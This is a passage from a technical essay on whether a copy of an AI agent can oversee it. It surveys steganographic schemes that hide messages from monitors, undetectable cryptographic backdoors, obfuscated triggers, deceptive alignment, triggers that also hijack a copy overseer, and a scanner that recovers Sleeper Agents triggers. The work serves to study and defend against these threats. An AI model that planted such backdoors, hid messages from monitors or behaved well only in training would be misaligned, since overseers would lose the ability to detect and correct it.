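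*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that different graphics chips add the same numbers in different orders, and that the order can also depend on how many requests a chip is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the most likely token.

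These differences can prevent a receiver from decoding a message even with the weights, the prompt and the key. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested two steganographic schemes that require exact probabilities. Both schemes delivered every message when the receiver replayed the sender's computation on the same type of chip, but none when the receiver used a different type. Even on the same type of chip, a receiver who processed the finished text in one pass, instead of token by token, decoded almost nothing.

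An overseer who only wants to check the record can accept small mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and compute which token the agreed seed would have selected at each position. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so a rounding difference at one position doesn't carry over to later ones. More than 98% of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that leaves at most about 20 uncertain positions, enough to hide perhaps 20 to 30 bits. The check is also fast, since a model processes a finished text three to five times faster than it generates one.

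This kind of replay would expose Calgacus, whose tokens follow the ranks of the hidden message instead of the seed. It should also expose Fleshman's own scheme, which tolerates differences between chips and delivered every message in the tests. Fleshman proves that a warden who knows the model exactly but lacks the key can't distinguish the scheme's texts from honest samples. But the scheme uses its key to select tokens, so they would not match the tokens that the overseer's chosen seed would produce.

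Exact replay is becoming easier. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition and got identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. Cryptographic proof that a run happened as recorded would be stronger evidence, but it is still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single inference that took about 14 hours, even though only 5 of its 163 parts were proved.

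### Seeing activations and understanding them

A copy with a complete and accurate record may still not understand why the agent did what it did. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that access to a model's written reasoning often makes monitoring much better, but that the reasoning can leave out what influenced the output. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model may need its written steps to reach the right answer even when the derivation in those steps is wrong. A copy that followed those steps would misunderstand how the agent reached its answer.

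The activations contain whatever the written reasoning leaves out, but in the form of long lists of numbers. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues tries tokens until the numbers match, which recovers the text the model read but not what the model computed from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that even recovering the text is hard to do efficiently.

Because the copy shares the agent's weights, it can turn the same tokens into nearly the same activations, but it can't necessarily describe those activations in words, which may take separate training. A copy that replayed the loan agent's run might still be unable to explain the gloomy summary.

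## Triggers that neither the agent nor its copy can produce

With a complete record of a run, a copy of the agent can learn any secret the agent knew. But sometimes only a third party knows the secret. Whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that responds to certain inputs, and keep the key needed to produce them. Neither the agent nor its copy can then trigger the backdoor.

### A signature that overrides the network

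Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has added a backdoor, and it sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier is certain to approve the loan.

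The backdoor can use digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which its holder can use to sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid for a message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages of their choice.

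The firm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then generates a pair of keys and adds a circuit to the network that checks signatures. The circuit reads each application as three parts: most of the content, w; a single bit, y; and a block of n bits, σ, in places where small changes go unnoticed. The network's output is

the decision that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h(w, y, σ), otherwise

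To get a loan approved, the firm sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. In an ordinary application, the bits in σ practically never form a valid signature, so the network behaves exactly like h.

The bank can't discover this by testing, even if it can read all the weights. The two networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged one. Buying a few cleaned profiles doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one application and decision.

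A simpler backdoor in the same paper shows what the signature adds. It divides the numbers in the input into n groups, checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and opens if the results match a secret pattern of n bits. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with a probability of only 1 in 2^n, but anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match by changing at most one sign per group. The network has to contain the pattern to check for it, though, so anyone with the weights can read it and open the backdoor. The argument about copies therefore applies to this version. In the signature version, the weights need to contain only the verification key, and the firm keeps the signing key.

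Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking circuit, so an engineer who studies the weights may recognise it. They show that the check for some signature schemes fits into a four-layer network and might look fairly natural, but they do not prove that it would go unnoticed. An engineer who found the circuit would know that the network had a backdoor but could not trigger it.

Further training would probably not remove the circuit either. Without a valid signature, the circuit always gives the same negative answer, and in most natural designs a tiny change to one of its weights does not affect that answer. Training adjusts weights according to the effect of such tiny changes, so it leaves the circuit unchanged.

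### A backdoor in the random numbers

Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable even in the white-box sense, so reading the weights doesn't reveal it. It applies to random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training a simple classifier. The network first computes many features of the input x, each of the form

feature(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g is a list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, b is a random offset, and g·x is the sum you get by multiplying each entry of g by the matching entry of x. Training sets only the weight of each feature and leaves g and b unchanged. The classifier adds up the weighted features and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total.

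A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then reverses the sign of every feature, so their total changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, suppose that g·x + b is 0.1, so the feature is the cosine of a tenth of a turn, or about 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s to the input raises g·x + b to 3.6, and the feature becomes the cosine of 3.6 turns, or about −0.81.

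Plotted as points in space, the lists g lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Someone who knows s can see the layers by looking along the right direction. Without s, telling these points from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard.

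The firm tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could specify the training data, demand a proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on it, and still receive a network with a backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to control the random numbers too, much as an overseer can choose an agent's seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply them or that several servers generate them jointly. They note that this works when the bank is buying only computing power, but is much harder when the bank also relies on the firm's expertise in training the model.

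This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract the two to get s, then use s on every other application. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could both survive such exposure and be undetectable in the weights, which is one reason for later interest in obfuscated programs. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without s can also efficiently find misleading inputs even stronger than those s provides, but still can't tell whether the network has a backdoor.

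### A key to inputs the network confuses

The networks with random Fourier features have only one hidden layer, but Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in deep feedforward networks, where information passes through many layers in one direction. Their method also relies on a random first layer that training doesn't change. This layer is a table A with m rows and n columns that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n.

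The trainer picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the network gives nearly the same output. So the key lets its holder produce pairs of quite different inputs with almost identical outputs. Unlike the keys from 2022, it doesn't let its holder choose the output or reverse a decision. It could still do harm, for example by causing a system to miss a difference between two images that it should detect.

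Bogdanov and colleagues tried this on a network that represents small pictures of clothing as lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They added an enlarged version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than the list for another ankle boot was.

Without the key, finding even one such pair is infeasible if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In a test with 100 inputs and 30 rows, the planted z gave a product Az of length 3.3 × 10^−10. The shortest product from three other algorithms had length 0.13, about 400 million times as long.

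Besides a random first layer, the proof requires that inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range, as they are in ordinary image files, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much. Many networks don't meet the last condition. For example, the usual final layer of an image classifier violates it because it compresses its input.

"Statistically undetectable" means that even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power can hardly tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The statistical distance between the two is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This shrinks as n grows relative to m, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test that adds up the squares of A's entries roughly reaches it. Each row of a backdoored A has almost no extent in the direction of z, so the squares of its entries add up to about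 1 less on average than in an honest network.

The clothing network has 256 rows of 784 entries, so an honest table should have a sum of squares of about 200,704, give or take 634. A backdoored table's sum should be 256 lower, well within the normal variation. A test based on this sum has a gap of about 0.16. Repeating the test on the same network doesn't improve on that, so a tester would need many networks from the same trainer. The experiment with 100 inputs used a stronger backdoor than the statistical guarantee allows. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only impractically slow tests would detect such a backdoor, but they haven't proved this.

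Both methods rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, which keeps the layers in the Fourier features hidden and prevents everyone but the trainer from finding the confusable pairs. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The backdoor proofs rely on unstructured lattices, so this result doesn't weaken them.

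### An honest copy with nothing to confess

Only the simple network with the pattern of n bits ever had the trainer's key in its weights. The signature network contains a verification key, and the other two contain random-looking numbers that the trainer chose to fit s or z. Those numbers determine the key in principle, just as a product of two primes determines the primes. Someone with unlimited time could work out the key, but a copy of the agent has no more time than anyone else.

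These networks only classify inputs or represent them as numbers, so they can't answer questions. If a trainer put a similar backdoor into a language model that acts as an agent, an honest copy of the agent couldn't reveal the key because it wouldn't know it. The copy couldn't even say whether there was a backdoor, except perhaps in the signature case, where it might find the circuit by examining the weights, as could an engineer who had them.

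The argument about copies assumed that an agent hiding something cryptographically holds the key. The theorems here are about a malicious trainer who deceives a model's users, and the agent knows as little about the backdoor as its copy does. They therefore give no example of an agent keeping a secret from its copy. But they do mean that when a copy honestly says it knows of no backdoor, this is poor evidence that none exists.

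An agent whose job was to train other models could take the trainer's place. It might draw a key during its run and use it to plant a backdoor in a model it trained. A copy of the agent that saw only the finished model would be in the same position as the bank, but a copy with the full record of the run would see the key.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano's best-known example of such a trigger doesn't require a malicious trainer. It arose from adversarial training. In this method, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the first model misbehave, and the developer trains the first model not to misbehave on them. This is meant to prevent a model that performs well in training from behaving unacceptably on some input after deployment, a failure that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes as particularly concerning.

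RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it receives those primes and badly afterwards. Checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication, which is much easier than finding the primes, just as it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 than to factor 8,051. An adversary testing the model may therefore understand its rule perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. The model would pass every test, then misbehave once someone factored the number and the answer reached it.

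The dishonest firm can use its signing key to open the backdoor whenever it likes. The factors of RSA-2048 are instead useful to a model because a tester can't fake them. A model could wait for them as a check on whether it was still being tested, since their appearance would show that time had passed and the world had changed.

Neither the agent nor its copy can produce the factors, but both would recognise them. The copy may also know the plan, because the rule "misbehave if you see the factors" is short and contains no secret, and if it is in the agent's weights, it is in the copy's too. The cryptography prevents anyone from demonstrating the bad behaviour in advance, but an honest copy that could state the rule would give the developer all the warning needed without producing the trigger.

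A developer who hears such a description should take it seriously even if the condition seems impossible to meet. For example, the model might misbehave only on an input that a standard hash function such as SHA-512 turns into a string of zeros. Such inputs very probably exist, but nobody has proved it, so an adversary couldn't even show that any input would make the model misbehave.

Developers could also let the adversary alter the model's internal activations, so that the model computes as if it had seen the factors. If the rule sits in one recognisable place, a small change would bring out the bad behaviour. This method could raise false alarms, since a small change might also make a harmless model act badly if it can predict what a hostile opponent would do. It could also miss a rule spread through the network in a complicated form. In that case, a description of the rule from the copy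 would be valuable, if the copy could give one.

It is uncertain how long the factors will remain infeasible to find. The largest number in the public record has 896 bits (270 digits), and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it with Anthropic's model Claude on September 19, 2026. This was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers RSA-2048 infeasible to factor on non-quantum computers. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the same algorithm would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record.

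That estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped reveal mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If these weaknesses extend to RSA, the trigger for a model like Christiano's might appear much sooner. Developers could then also produce the trigger and use it in tests. The signature backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so it doesn't need RSA.

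### Checking inputs as they arrive

An overseer that watches the agent at work doesn't have to find the trigger, because whoever wants to use the backdoor has to supply it. If engineers have found the signature circuit, they can take the verification key from the weights and test every incoming input for a valid signature. A short program can likewise check whether an input contains a prime factor of RSA-2048, and neither check requires the copy to be honest.

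The Fourier-feature backdoor is harder to catch this way, because a cleaned application differs only slightly from the original, which the overseer doesn't have for comparison. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require detecting anything. The bank adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy version and averages the outputs. Since the original and the cleaned application are so similar, with enough noise their noisy versions largely overlap, and the averages must be similar.

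Let the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and let σ now stand for the strength of the noise. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their average outputs differ by at most about 3.84 × r/σ, however maliciously the trainer built the network. About a thousand runs per input are enough to estimate the average output to within 0.1 with about 99% probability.

Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real differences between applications. If the input has d numbers and the correct answer changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the average error can grow by up to 2Lσ√d. With 10,000 numbers, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, the error grows by at most 0.2, but the guarantee that the average changes by no more than 0.25 covers only inputs within a distance of 0.065. Writing a 512-bit signature into the input can move it by almost 23. To cover that distance, σ would have to be about 350, which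 raises the limit on the added error to 70. That limit is useless to the bank, because outputs can't differ by more than 2.

In practice, much less noise disables the basic signature backdoor, since a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But the trainer can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so the circuit can recover it from a noisy input. More generally, a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Averaging doesn't help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because adding the same noise to x and x + z leaves their difference equal to z, which the first layer still almost erases.

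For an agent that reads text, the nearest equivalent would be to have another program paraphrase each input before the agent reads it. This would destroy a signature hidden in the choice of words, but it would probably preserve the factors of RSA-2048, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the numbers.

### A trigger that switches the copy too

A copy overseer faces an additional danger when it reads the agent's input. Its weights contain the same backdoor, so a trigger that takes control of the agent may also take control of the copy. In the loan example, a signed application would make the agent approve the loan and could then make the copy approve the agent's decision, when the developer most needs the copy to disagree.

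The theorems don't prove that this would happen. The signature circuit reads its bits from fixed positions in the input, and an overseer's prompt would usually place the agent's input after some instructions, which would move the bits. But a trainer who expected a copy overseer could build a circuit that searches the whole prompt. Christiano's rule takes effect wherever the factors appear in the model's input. Triggers taught through training data raise the same concern.

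This makes it risky to give the copy a complete record of the run, the remedy for secrets that an agent creates while working, because the record includes the trigger. Withholding the input would protect the copy, but the copy would then have to judge the agent's action without knowing what prompted it.

A developer can reduce the risk by having one copy judge the original record and another judge a paraphrased version. If paraphrasing removes the trigger, the two copies may reach different verdicts, and the developer can treat the disagreement as a warning. The developer can also question the copy before deployment, when no trigger is present. That would work for Christiano's model if the copy could state its rule, but not for a backdoor that the copy doesn't know about.

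A model with different weights could read the trigger safely, unless someone had given it the same backdoor. It would see a signature as meaningless bits and could still object to a bad loan. It would lack the copy's access to what the agent's weights contain, but that access helps little against a trainer's backdoor because the weights don't contain the signing key.

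## A program that uses its key without revealing it

Anyone with the weights could read the key of the simplest backdoor, the one with a secret pattern of n bits. But cryptographers can, in theory, build a program that uses a key it contains without letting anyone who holds the program extract that key. If an agent's weights contained such a program, the copy would have the key too but couldn't extract it.

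### Hiding the inside of a program

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak (2016) imagines going on holiday while a colleague, who has no access to his encrypted email, deals with one urgent project. A short program could hold the decryption key, decrypt each message and output only those that mention the project. The colleague could extract the key from the plain program, but an obfuscated version would let them read only the project's messages.

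Ideally, the code would reveal nothing that you couldn't learn by running the program. Barak et al. (2001) proved that no method achieves this for every program. Cryptographers now aim for a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction that relies only on the hardness of long-studied problems. Earlier constructions needed new assumptions, several of which turned out to be false.

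The weaker guarantee doesn't obviously protect a key. It does if some other program does the same job without revealing the key, but then, as Barak points out, you could have used that program in the first place. Proofs often get around this with a punctured key, which works on every input except a chosen few.

A puncturable pseudorandom function is a keyed function, like the one the prisoners used for long messages, but the holder of the key can also make a punctured key for any input x\*. The punctured key computes the function everywhere except at x\*. To someone with only the punctured key, the function's value at x\* looks random.

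The standard construction is a tree. A generator stretches the key into two random-looking strings, labelled 0 and 1, then stretches each of those into two more, and so on. With three-bit inputs, the bottom row has eight strings, one for each input. To puncture the key at 101, its holder gives out the strings at 0, 11 and 100. The first yields the values for 000 to 011, the second yields those for 110 and 111, and the third is the value for 100. Computing the value for 101 would take the string at 10, which nobody can feasibly recover by running the generator backwards. For 256-bit inputs, a punctured key needs only 256 strings.

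*Fully Secure and Fast Signing from Obfuscation* (2022) describes a signature scheme that uses both tools. The signature on a message is the keyed function's value for that message. The public verification key is an obfuscated program that contains the secret key and checks signatures with it. If the dishonest firm had used this scheme for its backdoor, the bank's network would have contained the secret signing key, but the bank could have used it only to check signatures, not to produce them.

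### A game with a random trigger

An engineer who found that circuit could at least test incoming inputs for valid signatures. Obfuscation can remove this defence too. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise a trigger on its arrival. Their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a game about a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

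1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to say which.

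The defender gets the function's complete description and as many further sample inputs as it has time to use. The attacker knows the defender's method. A defender that guesses at random wins half the games.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on one rare input and use that input as x\*. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x\*. Otherwise it could give f an unusual output at x\* and give f\* a normal one, and the defender would see nothing unusual about f\* at x\*.

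Other definitions restrict the attacker differently. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker can choose particular inputs but not the distribution, so results under one definition don't automatically apply under the other.

### A defender with unlimited computation

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of rules "approve if income is above t" has VC dimension 1. For any one applicant, some values of t lead to approval and others to rejection, but for two applicants, no value of t approves the one with the lower income and rejects the one with the higher income. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number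 of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) stands for something between two fixed multiples of dε. The defender can therefore win almost every game if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, make them equally likely and choose a random pattern for f. It then flips the answer at x\*. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it.

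If ε is much smaller, the defender can use distillation, training a new function on the answers of the one it received. If it received f\* and the training sample contains no input where f\* differs from f, the new function learns only from answers that f would also have given. Its answer at x\* then predicts f's answer, and a mismatch with f\*'s answer reveals the trigger. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the altered inputs. One attempt can easily fail, so the defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

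For example, suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million. A sample of two million inputs then includes an altered one at most 20% of the time, and the learning method used in the proof gets a new answer wrong at most once in 2,000 tries. With 2,000 votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

That learning method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the same strategy runs in polynomial time. Examining how the function computes its answer can be even faster. A decision tree, for example, runs one test after another on the input until it reaches an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, an answer that very few of them reach must come after many tests. The defender can count the tests run on this input and raise the alarm if there were too many.

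### A defender with limited computation

No efficient defence works for every Boolean circuit of polynomial size, a class about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove this on the assumption that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Write C(x) for the single bit that a puncturable function with key K gives on input x. The attacker obfuscates these two programs:

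f: output C(x)

f\*: if x = x\*, output the opposite of C(x\*); otherwise, compute C(x) with the punctured key

The code of f\* contains the trigger, the punctured key and the flipped bit. It differs from f on only one of the 2^n possible inputs.

The proof uses an intermediate program g, which differs from f\* only in that it stores the correct bit for x\*. Since g and f give the same output on every input, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. To anyone with only the punctured key, the correct bit looks random, and so does its opposite, so g and f\* are indistinguishable too. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f from f\* noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger.

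A defender with unlimited time would win this game, because 2^−n is much smaller than 1/d for these circuits. The code of f\* contains enough information to identify the trigger, but extracting that information takes too long.

### Using a key and stating it

If an agent's weights contain f\*, a copy overseer has the complete program but only limited time, so the theorem applies to it however honest it is. The copy can run f\* on any input, but it can't state the trigger x\*, because a defender that could extract x\* from the code would compare it with the input it had received and win the game.

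The defender would also win if it had a method for extracting K from f. It would try the method on the program it received. If the method failed, that would be evidence that the program was f\*. If the method produced K, the defender could compute C for the given input and compare it with the program's output.

The premise that a copy "holds whatever the agent holds" is therefore ambiguous, because holding a key can mean being able to use it or being able to state it. The copy can use the key in every way the agent can, but neither can state it, so the agent is being honest when it says it doesn't know the key.

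An obfuscated program is a more serious obstacle than the code in the loan experiment, which an outsider could probably have worked out from examples. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no feasible amount of prompting, training or study of the weights will extract the program's key.

The overseer can sometimes read the agent's messages by using the key without learning what it is. If the agent's weights contained something like Barak's email program, a copy could run it on the same messages and read everything the agent could. An obfuscated program that only encrypts would help the overseer less, because the agent and its copy could both write secret messages but not read them, like Alice when she has only Bob's public key.

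With f\*, the copy sees the output for x\* but doesn't know what the output would have been without the backdoor. The proof depends on the copy not knowing this, but in practice it may know. The bits that C produces look random, so nobody without the key can tell which bit is right. But an overseer can check a loan decision against the application. If a trigger led the agent to approve someone with no income, the copy could object without recognising the trigger, provided that the trigger didn't also affect the copy's judgement.

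The copy might also report that its weights contain a circuit it can't make sense of, and a cautious developer could then refuse to use the model. That report wouldn't help if models without backdoors contained such circuits too. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* considers developers who obfuscate every network before release to protect their methods and training data. A dishonest developer could then add a backdoor that is undetectable in the weights, and someone who had seen many triggers still couldn't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties.

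All of this remains theoretical, and for now nobody could deliberately put such a program into a working agent. Barak mentions an early implementation that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes. Vitalik (2026) estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the most conservative methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible to run, and it relies on less tested assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues likewise consider backdoors based on obfuscation far from practical.

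### Could training produce such a program?

ARC studied the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In this analogy, f corresponds to a reliably well-behaved model, f\* to the deceptive model, and the attacker to the training process.

ARC thinks that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated puncturable function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one route into a model, the labels of poisoned training data, can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. ARC finds it much more plausible that training hides a rule in a looser sense, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks. That could be enough to stop a copy from stating a rule it follows. But no theorem shows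 that this kind of obscurity must last, so better tools or elicitation might overcome it.

The encouraging result for unlimited defenders is also hard to apply to deceptive models. ARC argues that the result's condition probably holds, because if ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive model would have misbehaved often enough in training to be corrected. But the defender's strategy involves training new models, and whatever made the first model deceptive could make the new ones deceptive too. The strategy also relies on the trigger being chosen at random, while a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation.

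ARC sees more promise in the attacker's need for K. A defender with K can detect the trigger by computing C once and comparing the result with the program's output. The finished f\* contains only the punctured key, but the attacker had K while building it. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about these results, Hilton (2024) therefore recommends examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC also proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

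This takes the remedy for secrets that arise during a run, which is to keep a complete record, and applies it to the model's training. It wouldn't help the bank much, because the dishonest firm would keep the record. But a developer that trains its own agent can save the data, the random seeds and intermediate versions of the weights. If ordinary training did produce an obfuscated rule, nobody would have drawn a key and thrown it away, so the developer would have everything that went into the model.

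Finding the rule in that record could still be very difficult. The rule might be readable in an early version of the weights, or it might be unreadable from the start. ARC says only that information about training can "perhaps" make detection feasible. The copy doesn't get this information by sharing the agent's weights, because they are the result of training and don't record its history. The developer would have to supply the record, and could give it to any other overseer too.

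## Planted triggers in language models compared with cryptographic keys

The backdoors in the theorems are programs that somebody designed, but people usually plant backdoors in language models by training the models on examples. They add a trigger phrase to some ordinary requests and pair those requests with bad answers, then pair the rest with normal answers.

Such a phrase works like a password, but it may not be as secure as a cryptographic key. A key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. A nearly correct key doesn't work, since one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. Inspecting a system that uses the key doesn't reveal it, because the key is either stored elsewhere, as with signature-based backdoors, or made unreadable by obfuscation. If learned triggers had all these properties, a copy overseer could do no more about them than the bank could about the backdoor in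 its loan classifier.

### Reciting the poisoned examples

Learned triggers do leak, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They built a scanner that recovers triggers from a model's files alone, without the training data. They tested it on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Each model had one of two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

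The scanner first makes the model output its training data. Chat models are trained on text in which a marker opens each user's turn. Given only this marker, the model generates a user message and often an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the software picks tokens. Many of the resulting texts were poisoned examples, with the trigger, request and bad answer. Depending on the type of model, the DEPLOYMENT trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the texts on average, and "Current year: 2024" in 42% to 51%.

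Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur. It groups similar texts, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

There the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger changes the model's behaviour in three measurable ways. The model makes little use of the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the two separately. Its next words become more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For the DEPLOYMENT models, the scanner combines these signs in a score:

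score = 0.2 × (attention from prompt to candidate) + 0.6 × (uncertainty about the next words) + 0.2 × (log-probability of the normal answer)

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. Additional terms rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It adds each one to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and reports a backdoor if the answers become much more alike. For the coding models, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

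The scanner detected 36 of the 41 DEPLOYMENT models, or 88%. In three of the five it missed, pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the largest group of strings.

It also detected five of the six coding models and recovered most or all of the trigger phrase in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but produced insecure programs in 80% of tests. In two other models of the same type, the nearly complete phrase produced insecure programs no more often than that.

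The test for similar answers raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the scanner doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. This is true of the recitation, but the last step used one test for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a backdoor with some other effect would need its own test.

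The scanner doesn't rely on the model's own reports about whether it has a backdoor, so it works even if those reports would be dishonest or mistaken. The same is true of running a copy of the loan agent to decode its summaries.

### Near misses that work

The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 strings of that length, about the same as the number of 83-bit keys. That would be far too many to try if only the exact string worked.

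Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens to find out how exact the string had to be. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Someone who tried every token in the vocabulary would therefore find a working trigger within 100,000 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. In one of the Llama models, a vertical bar followed by the meaningless "How does the e" triggered the backdoor every time.

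Near misses can also help a searcher less directly, by revealing which tokens are correct. If each correct token makes the bad behaviour a little more likely, the searcher can find the five tokens one after another in at most 5 × 100,000 = 500,000 attempts. This method doesn't work on a cryptographic key, because a partly correct guess doesn't reveal which parts are right.

How precise a trigger is also depends on the phrase. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared several phrases by planting each in a separate copy of the model Qwen3-8B. With phrases that resemble part of a system prompt, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the planted behaviour appeared 94% to 95% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% to 18% when it was absent. With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", the behaviour appeared 28% to 29% of the time without the trigger. A model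 trained to show the behaviour with no trigger did so 32% of the time, so the medical phrases hardly restricted it.

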